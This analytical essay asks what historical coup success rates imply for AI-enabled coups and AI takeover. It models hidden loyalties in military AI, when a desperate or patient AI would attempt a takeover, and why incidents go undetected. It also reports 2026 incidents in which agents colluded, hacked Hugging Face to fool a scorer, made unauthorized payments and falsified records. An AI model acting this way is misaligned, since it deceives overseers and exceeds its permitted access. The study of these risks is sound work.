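Robots that obey the sitting leader would make an ordinary coup harder. Human guards may change sides if the plotters offer them a future under the new government, but robots have no careers to protect. The same robots would make a self-coup easier, because the leader would no longer have to worry about soldiers refusing illegal orders. Davidson thinks an American president attempting a self-coup would get little help from today's military, whose members are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too.

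Plotters could still get past loyal robots by hacking them or by hiding a loyalty in their software. They usually have to win over human units one by one, whereas a single flaw could affect every machine that runs the same program. Suppose they must neutralize five units and have a 30 percent chance with each. If the five outcomes are independent, the chance of neutralizing all of them is:

0.3⁵ = 0.2 percent

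If one flaw opens all five, the chance is 30 percent.

A ruler would also still need engineers to maintain the machines. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) summarizes an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who sometimes abandoned the emperors they protected. Because a ruler can't evaluate their work, the engineers could delay a warning or disable a camera system just as a rival tries to take power. The Russian government seems to know how much it needs such people. When IT specialists began leaving in 2022, it gave tech workers draft deferments and subsidized their mortgages.

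This is a good objection to the idea that a dictator could soon rule alone. It is weaker against the scenarios of Davidson and colleagues, who assume AI that can also do the engineers' work. Gunitsky doesn't expect systems to run themselves in the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who thinks they soon will.

#### Commanders who wait

In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser. A few officers hack it so that it tells every commander at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This could work better than seizing a radio station, because commanders may trust the adviser more than an announcer speaking at gunpoint. If the commanders all knew they used the same system, each could also guess what the others had heard.

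The defenders could use AI to check such claims and contact other units quickly. In a divided army, the side with working communications would have a large advantage, as it does now. So AI could help plotters win over hesitant commanders or help defenders reassure them, and there is no strong reason to expect one effect to be larger in general.

Designers might program automated units to stand down whenever their orders are in dispute. If every unit did so, nobody could use them for a coup. But if a plotter had secretly changed a tenth of them, the rest would stand down and become the passive 90 percent that Davidson describes.

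#### Crowds and strikes

Crowds can stop a coup because soldiers are reluctant to shoot civilians and may take a large protest as a sign that the plotters are losing. Robots need not react in either way. Davidson imagines a president who uses drones to send protesters home, probably without killing many, where human troops would have refused. In South Korea in 2024, citizens helped delay the soldiers long enough for lawmakers to vote, but they might not have been able to delay robots for as long.

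Strikes and other forms of non-cooperation would also lose force if AI could do the strikers' jobs. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that returned power to civilians because so much of society was unhappy with it. That sort of pressure usually takes months or years to work, so removing it would mostly affect how long a junta lasts and would hardly change the success rate, which depends on the first seven days.

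#### Foreign help

In most countries, AI would probably give foreigners more influence over the outcome of a coup, because few governments can build the most advanced systems themselves. Gunitsky cites the United Arab Emirates, which plans to hand half of its federal government's operations to AI agents within two years. Its largest data center project will be operated by two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the end of the month. A ruler or plotter who depended on AI supplied by a foreign company could lose access to it during a coup.

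The United States and China build their own systems, so foreign governments would have much less influence there, though they might try hacking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a cyberattack, unlike bombing, could give an enemy control of an automated army. Powell and Thyne would not count that as a coup, because foreigners would be the main actors.

### What the defenders would have

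AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked Davidson why other people wouldn't use powerful AI to stop a coup. Davidson answered that the two sides might not have equal access. A small group could keep the best systems for itself, and a president who controls the military's robots also decides what software they run. His opponents might have excellent AI advisers but be unable to command any of the military's drones.

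This answer works better for presidents than for company leaders. A president can demand loyal machines in public and claim a legal right to them. Company leaders would have to hide an AI's loyalty to them from their own staff, outside testers and the military, perhaps for years. If someone kept a copy of the model, a new test could expose the loyalty long afterward. Davidson also expects an automated army to use hundreds of AI systems for different equipment, and he thinks controlling them all might be too hard.

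#### Several suppliers

Buying from several companies makes a hidden loyalty harder to use. Davidson suggests letting one company's AI control each robot and giving another company's AI the power to shut it down. If each system had a 10 percent chance of being secretly loyal to the same plotter, and these chances were independent, both would be loyal only 1 percent of the time:

0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent

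Weapons from rival makers may not be independent of each other. Davidson and colleagues point out that the makers could all use the leading company's AI to design them, so one hidden flaw could end up in all the weapons.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws the same parallel with De Bruin's work on rival armed forces. It argues that rival computer systems protect a government only if no single coalition can block every way of regaining control. Suppose a government buys three backup command systems from three companies but runs them all in one data center. Whoever controls the building can disable all three, so having three suppliers makes the government look safer than it is.

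#### Machines that refuse

Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. They also suggest dividing command of military AI among many people, giving humans a simple off-switch, and perhaps barring autonomous weapons from firing on their own country's citizens.

If this worked, automated forces could be more reliable than soldiers who back the likely winner. A false claim that the army had already changed sides would have no effect on a machine that always refused illegal orders, whatever other units did. With enough such machines, both ordinary coups and self-coups would nearly always fail.

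But the law is often least clear during a coup. South Korea's Assembly took about two and a half hours to vote against President Yoon's martial law decree. During that time, a robot ordered to seal the building would have had to decide whether the decree was valid. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems usually know less than people about what is going on, so someone could feed them false news or keep trying legal arguments until one worked.

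They also concede that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards before trying to seize power. The safeguards are therefore likely to work better against officers and company executives than against heads of government, who already had the best odds of success.

### More attempts or better odds?

AI could cause many more successful coups without changing the success rate much. If it improves everyone's chances, more groups will reach the odds at which they are willing to attempt a coup, and many of them will only just reach those odds.

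Suppose there are 100 groups of potential plotters, and each acts only if its chance of success is at least 50 percent. Without AI, their chances are spread evenly between 0 and 60 percent. In the second row, AI adds 20 percentage points to each group's chance. In the third, it subtracts 20, with a minimum of zero.

| | Range of chances | Groups that act | Success rate | Successful coups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
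| Without AI | 0–60% | 17 | 55% | 9 |
| AI helps plotters | 20–80% | 50 | 65% | 33 |
| AI helps defenders | 0–40% | 0 | – | 0 |

When AI helps the plotters, the number of successful coups more than triples, but the success rate rises by only 10 percentage points. In Capozza's model, where plotters act as soon as they reach their threshold, the rate would not rise. If AI helps the defenders instead, nobody attempts a coup, so there is no success rate to measure.

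Smaller conspiracies would also be harder to discover. If each member has a 5 percent chance of giving the plot away, a plot with 20 members stays secret 36 percent of the time, and a plot with three members stays secret 86 percent of the time. More plots would become open attempts, but the usual success rate would not reflect this because it counts only open attempts.

The success rate could rise a lot if AI created sudden opportunities to seize power. A president might realize one day that he already commands an army of robots that will obey any order, which would put his chances far above his threshold for trying. Davidson and colleagues suspect that many people would seize power only if they happened to get an opportunity like this. But nobody has experience with AI-enabled coups, so plotters could badly misjudge their chances. The most overconfident would tend to act first, and many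 of them would fail.

There may also be no clear attempt to count. A leader who replaces officials with loyal AI over ten years may never do anything that researchers could record as a coup attempt on a particular date. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, put more emphasis on gradual concentration of power in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* likewise treats consolidation by people already in power as more plausible than a coup.

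### Published estimates

Few people have published probabilities. The two below measure different things, and neither measures the chance that an attempted AI-enabled coup succeeds.

When AXRP asked about the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson replied, "if I had to pluck a number, I'd say 10%", and called the figure "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would control extremely capable AI and that their leaders would use it to gain some influence. He was less sure that an executive would do something as extreme as building in a secret loyalty, or that it would work. He suggested two steps of about 40 percent each, which gives:

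0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent

He then wondered whether his 10 percent should be higher, since a coup could come from either a company or the government. The context suggests that the two steps are the decision to try and the success of the attempt. If so, he was assuming a success rate of about 40 percent. That is close to the historical rate for ordinary coups, but he improvised the numbers rather than taking them from coup data.

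nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post from Forethought's newsletter, gives a probability of about 23 percent that "fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future". The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. It comes from gut feeling and a simple model that itself uses gut estimates, with wide ranges.

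Routes that involve a head of government make up most of the 23 percent. Those that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percent, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and stop it. This agrees with the coup record, in which people who already control the state do best. But one of the two largest routes is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, which isn't a coup, so the 23 percent isn't directly comparable to Davidson's 10 percent.

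Skeptics have written more about AI seizing power for itself than about people using AI to seize power. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that military power is much harder to seize than many people suggest, but he is writing about rogue AI.

### Rich, long-standing democracies

The most advanced AI companies outside China are mostly in rich, long-standing democracies, and such countries have had almost no ordinary coup attempts since 1950. One possible exception came in April 1961, when French generals in Algiers rebelled against President Charles de Gaulle and gave up within days. But France may not count as a long-standing democracy at that point, because its previous republic had collapsed during an army revolt only three years earlier.

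Chile is the better-known case of an old democracy falling to a coup. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how the army overthrew President Salvador Allende in September 1973, ending 46 years of democratic rule. His coalition's share of the vote had risen from 36 percent in 1970 to 44 percent six months before the coup, but this did not prevent it. Chile was not rich, however. South Korea in 2024 was rich and had been democratic for more than three decades, but Yoon's move was a self-coup.

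Nearly all the attempts against democracies in Qi's data must have taken place in poorer or younger ones, so their average success rate is little help in estimating the odds that an attempt would succeed in the United States or Britain. There are too few closer cases to calculate a useful rate. If a generous count found three attempts in rich, long-standing democracies, all of them failures, Wilson's formula would put the success rate anywhere between 0 and 56 percent.

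The lack of attempts is more informative. At Qi's average rate for democracies, 2.3 attempts per 100 country-years, two dozen such countries would have had about 39 attempts over seventy years (1,680 country-years). Since they had so few, potential plotters there must have had little to gain or thought they would probably fail. They could expect to fail partly because most soldiers in these countries would refuse to take part and assume that their colleagues would refuse too. A president with an obedient automated army would not need those soldiers, so the long absence of coups is much weaker evidence about what would happen if he tried.

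## What can the rate say about AI systems that seek power themselves?

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power for their own ends, against the wishes of the people who built them and without a president or general behind them. The coup record is mainly relevant to one step in the argument that this could happen, namely whether AI systems that had begun to seize power would get all of it.

### Carlsmith's fifth premise

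*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument into six premises about AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. The table gives Carlsmith's probability that each premise comes true by 2070 if all the earlier ones do.

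| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% |
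| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 5 percent

Carlsmith's fifth premise is that some of these attempts to gain power grow "(in aggregate) to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity", where "~" means "nearly".

Carlsmith based his 40 percent estimate on reasons for both a lower and a higher number. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of losing control of the world. AI systems would still need computing power, money, and factories or human helpers, and they would face defenders with AI of their own. Serious incidents could also lead to recalls, new laws or international bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power. But a world that suffered that much damage would already have failed to respond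 well enough to smaller warnings. Carlsmith compares this failure to climate change, which governments have discussed at the highest levels since the late 1960s but have not solved.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent. He gave no new figures for the individual premises, so the paper's figure for the fifth premise is still 40 percent. The total is proportional to that figure, so the original estimate would be 2.6 percent with 20 percent for the fifth premise and 10.3 percent with 80 percent.

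In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes an earlier part of the argument, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power as a means to them. He argues that the argument needs a strong version of this claim, and that none of the leading defenses of the claim succeeds. If he is right, takeover attempts are less likely, but we would learn nothing about how an attempt would end.

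### The argument from failed coups

The hopeful argument is that coups often fail even though the plotters are insiders with rank and weapons, so AI systems without legal authority would probably fail too.

The coup record doesn't support "probably", because 246 of 491 attempts failed, which suggests even odds. To get a lower chance of success, one has to argue that AI systems would resemble combat officers, who succeeded 29 percent of the time, more than elite officers, who succeeded 76 percent of the time. Which group they resemble more depends on the jobs people have given them. A system that relays orders to a whole army is in a position rather like a chief of staff's, but coup data don't cover a system that answers customers' emails, because it is outside the state.

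AI systems might also avoid the most common cause of failure. Many coups fail because other units don't join, and officers have to guess what their colleagues will do. Copies of one AI model could predict each other more easily because they run the same program. Carlsmith thinks copies may be able to coordinate and share information much better than groups of people can.

The similarity between copies of a model could also help the defenders. A developer can put a model in a staged crisis thousands of times and see whether it joins a revolt, which no ruler can do with a colonel. This works only if the model can't tell the staged crisis from a real one.

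People may also resist an AI takeover longer than they would a coup. Officers often accept a coup they dislike because they expect to keep their careers under the new government and want to avoid a civil war. If they expected to lose everything under AI rule, they would have much less reason to join the winning side.

### Hanson's comparison with ordinary coups

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, the economist Robin Hanson uses coups as a reason not to worry much about AI yet. He counts as a coup any case in which the managers of a firm or army stop answering to its owners or government. He argues that the world is used to this danger and that the usual ways of handling it seem good enough. If a taxi company's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the company would soon notice and replace it. Competition between AI systems would limit the harm any one of them could do, and liability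 insurance could cover much of the rest.

Hanson would worry more if AI advanced in sudden leaps that could let one system overpower all the others. He thinks this is unlikely because most technologies have improved gradually, so he sees little value in designing controls long before anyone knows in detail what the systems will do.

He gives no failure rate for coups, and the record supports only part of his case. Most governments are safe from coups because people rarely attempt them, not because attempts reliably fail. So the "usual methods" seem to work mainly by giving insiders reasons not to try, such as pay, promotion and the threat of prison. It isn't clear that any of these would matter to an AI system.

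In an online exchange, a critic told Hanson that many people who expect gradual progress are worried too. The critic argued that AI systems from rival companies might still combine against humans, just as European powers divided up Africa while competing with each other. Hanson replied that he could believe AI systems would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against people. The critic also compared humans facing AI to horses facing humans. Hanson pointed out that horses didn't build humans, and that humans didn't start out in the service of particular horses.

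The critic answered by imagining an island empire. In 1500 its people begin to hire European servants and craftsmen, but their religion forbids them to learn how European technology works. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the islanders 100 to 1 and run the economy. The critic thought it very unlikely that the islanders would still be in charge, even though the Europeans had arrived gradually and on the islanders' terms.

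Hanson and the critic disagree mostly about whether AI systems would side with each other or with the people they work for. If Hanson is right, rival AI systems would protect people much as rival armed units protect rulers from coups. We can't tell from the coup record who is right, because the soldiers in those units were also human and often had a personal stake in the ruler's survival.

### Base rates from other events

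Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, made a broader search for base rates in 2023. He looked for classes of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to. His summary covers six:

- the rise of a much more intelligent species
- known threats of human extinction, such as asteroids
- the power of governments and corporations
- major inventions
- existing AI systems
- defective products

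His reference classes do not include coups. His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes, with averages between about 0.03 and 4 percent. His estimates of the chance that AI controls the resources people now have ranged from 5 to 60 percent, with averages between about 16 and 26 percent.

The 5 to 60 percent is closer to an expected share of resources, and it includes control that people might welcome, so it does not measure the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds. One of the inputs is government spending as a share of the American economy, which does not involve anyone seizing power.

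The results also vary widely within a single class. His figures for the share of species that die out because a more intelligent one arises range from 0 to 67 percent. The weighted average is 6.7 percent with one standard method and 0.5 percent with another.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. For example, people who rely more on what humans did to other animals should be more worried about AI.

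Coups would be a reasonable seventh class. Unlike asteroids and faulty cars, plotters are trying to take power while other people try to stop them. The main weakness of the comparison is that plotters and defenders in a coup have roughly equal abilities, but an AI takeover is most worrying if the two sides' abilities are unequal.

### Seizing power and keeping it

Coup researchers count a success after seven days in one country. Carlsmith's fifth premise requires nearly all of humanity to lose power for good. One can split the chance of that outcome into two factors:

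chance of lasting takeover, given an attempt = chance of seizing power × chance of then keeping it everywhere

The coup record is evidence about the first factor only, and only at the scale of one country, because nobody in it tried to rule the world. It isn't evidence about whether an AI's rule would be permanent. Every coup leader eventually dies, so the rate of permanent rule among them has to be zero.

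The second factor could be low because an AI system that controlled one country would still face all the others, some of which have nuclear weapons and advanced AI, but it could also be high because software doesn't age and can store copies of itself in many places. Carlsmith mentions reasons of both kinds. In a war, AI systems might be immune to biological weapons and hard to retaliate against, but people built the world's infrastructure for human use.

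Some outcomes would fall between success and failure. Carlsmith considers cases in which people end up sharing power with a system because they can't remove it, or won't accept the damage that removing it would do. For example, shutting down the whole internet might get rid of every copy of the system, but few governments would want to do that. He doubts that sharing power would last if the system had long-term goals, since it would keep getting chances to gain more.

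The premise could also hold without any one attempt succeeding, because the words "in aggregate" cover a world in which many AI systems each gain some power until people have little left. There might be no single event in that process that looks like a coup, so a success rate per attempt could leave it out entirely.

### Desperate and patient systems

The launch threshold, the lowest chance of success at which plotters would act, could be very different for AI systems than for officers. As before, it is (C − D) / (B + C), where B is the value of success, C the cost of failure and D the cost of waiting. Suppose B and C are both 10:

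system that expects its developers to replace it soon, D = 9: threshold 5 percent

system that expects its chances to keep improving, D = −9: threshold 95 percent

If the developers will delete a system whether or not it rebels, it is no worse off trying and failing than waiting, so even a tiny chance of success gives it reason to attempt a takeover. A system that loses little by waiting may do nothing suspicious until it is nearly sure to win. Carlsmith expects some systems to behave well long after people start using them, because seeking power openly isn't yet worth the risk.

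How long a system can wait before it tries to take power depends partly on what it expects of its successors. Companies replace their models often, so a system that cares only about its own survival can't wait long. One that expects later models to share its goals can leave the attempt to them. It would also have more to lose from a failed attempt, because failure could lead people to change how they train those later models.

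Patient systems can also misjudge their chances, as human plotters and governments do. A system that wrongly estimates its chance of success at 95 percent will act too early, and people may then be able to stop it.

If Capozza is right that the success rate reflects what plotters have to gain and lose, AI systems with different stakes would succeed at a different rate against the same defenses.

A low success rate could also coexist with a high risk. Imagine ten attempts, nine by desperate systems with a 5 percent chance each and one by a patient system with a 95 percent chance. If they are independent:

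expected success rate: (9 × 0.05 + 0.95) / 10 = 14 percent

chance that at least one succeeds: 1 − (0.95⁹ × 0.05) = 97 percent

If the desperate systems acted first, people would most likely see nine failures in a row before the one success. After those failures, they might conclude that AI takeovers don't work.

### Many small chances

Even if no system is patient and every attempt is a long shot, the risks can add up. With 50 independent attempts that each have a 2 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

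1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64 percent

Carlsmith makes the same point without the arithmetic. Any one decision to use a risky system may add very little danger, but many companies and governments will make such decisions.

Attempts by AI systems would probably not be independent, however. Perhaps there is an even chance that the defenses are perfect and an even chance that each attempt has a 4 percent chance of success. The average is still 2 percent per attempt, but the chance of at least one success in 50 falls:

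0.5 × (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) = 44 percent

People would also learn from the failures. If they improved their defenses enough to halve an attempt's chance of success after every ten attempts, starting from 2 percent, the total chance would be 32 percent. If AI systems improved faster than the defenses did, it would be higher than 64 percent. A lasting takeover would also be much worse than the fall of a single government, because people might never be able to undo it.

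### How much should each past coup count?

One way to use the coup record without trusting it too much is to count each coup as only a fraction of a relevant case. A common method starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which amounts to treating every possible success rate as equally likely. It then adds the real cases. If each of the 491 attempts counts as a hundredth of a case, they add 2.45 successes and 2.46 failures:

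(1 + 2.45) / (2 + 4.91) = 49.9 percent

This is an estimate of the first factor, the chance of seizing power. The 90 percent range is about 20 to 80 percent. If the assumptions are right, such a range should contain the true value nine times in ten. The table shows how the range depends on the weight given to each coup.

| Weight of each past coup | Equivalent number of relevant cases | Central estimate | 90% range |
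|---|---|---|---|
| One full case | 491 | 50% | 46–54% |
| A tenth | 49 | 50% | 39–61% |
| A hundredth | 4.9 | 50% | 21–79% |
| A thousandth | 0.5 | 50% | 7–93% |
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 5–95% |

We can't determine from data which row is right. Measuring how well coups predict AI takeovers would require comparing coups with AI takeover attempts, and there have been none.

Comparisons among human plotters show roughly how wrong the coup average can be. The average differs from the success rates of elite officers, combat officers and leaders who attempt self-coups by 20 to 30 percentage points. A range of 20 to 80 percent allows for errors of that size, so a weight of one hundredth isn't absurd. But AI systems may differ from officers much more than presidents do.

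The central estimate of 50 percent is less informative than it looks. It is the same in every row, including the last, because the method starts at 50 percent before it uses any coups. A skeptic might start with one imaginary success and nine failures, and a pessimist with nine successes and one failure. Here is where each ends up if a coup counts as a hundredth of a case:

skeptic: (1 + 2.45) / (10 + 4.91) = 23 percent

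pessimist: (9 + 2.45) / (10 + 4.91) = 77 percent

Each has moved 13 points toward the middle, but they still disagree strongly. If each coup counted as a full case, both would end up within one point of 50 percent.

The result also depends on which coups are counted. With the same weight of one hundredth and the original starting point, it is 63 percent using only coups by elite officers and 38 percent using only coups by combat officers.

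Multiplying by the second factor, keeping power, makes the estimate even vaguer, because there is no record for it. The values for it below are arbitrary.

| Chance of seizing power | 10% chance of keeping it everywhere | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| 80% | 8% | 40% | 72% |

Carlsmith's 40 percent lies well inside this spread, but so would almost any other moderate number. His figure is also conditional on AI systems having already caused a trillion dollars of damage, and it covers everything they do, whereas the coup rate covers single attempts. The coup record therefore neither confirms nor contradicts it.

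### Were the incidents of 2026 failed attempts?

A record of failed AI takeovers would be better evidence than coups, and the incidents of 2026 might look like the start of one. In the most serious incident, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

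The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

The models in the other cases OpenAI has disclosed appear to have had similarly limited aims. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that made an unauthorized payment from a cryptocurrency wallet to complete a task, and another that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission.

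By the standards of coup researchers, none of these was an attempt to seize power. The agents in July, like the Nepalese police who revolted over bad food, weren't trying to remove anybody from power. The agents cooperated in secret and broke rules on a large scale, as a takeover would require, but they did it to pass a test.

Counting the incidents as failed takeovers would also give false comfort. OpenAI had disclosed 19 by mid-October, and zero successes in 19 attempts would put the success rate between 0 and 17 percent by Wilson's formula. That range would be meaningless if none of the incidents was a takeover attempt.

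The incidents are still evidence against part of Hanson's argument. He wrote that one firm's loss of control over its AI wouldn't threaten others much, yet OpenAI's agents attacked a different company. He also expected firms to notice quickly when an AI stopped doing its job. That may be true of a taxi scheduler, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that its agents had begun colluding in the spring. After the staff cleaned up from one escape, the agents escaped again two days later without anyone noticing.

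#### The cases nobody caught

Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. Carlsmith's example of an easy correction was a lab noticing an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shutting it down. The unauthorized payment from the cryptocurrency wallet happened on 26 June, and Forlini reports that OpenAI found out in September.

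If discovery can take that long, there may be other undiscovered cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog of 44 cases that began with a risk report covering February and March 2026, warns that companies may have missed or not reported much worse ones. None of the agents in the catalog disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, and they appeared to be far from able to set up an AI operation that could survive a determined effort to shut it down. In July, however, some agents falsified small parts of their own records, according to METR.

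Missing cases would distort a record of AI power grabs differently from the coup record, in which most missing cases are failures. The recorded AI cases are the ones people caught. An agent that gained a foothold and hid it would be missing, and a complete takeover might leave nobody to keep the record. A list of contained incidents will therefore show a success rate of zero however dangerous the systems are.

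The number of incidents will also be hard to interpret. Since the attack, OpenAI has strengthened its security, cut off its models' access to the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring. If these measures work, there should be fewer incidents. But Carlsmith also expects fewer visible incidents as AI systems get better at predicting what people will detect, even if the systems are no safer. If there are few incidents in 2027, either explanation could be right.
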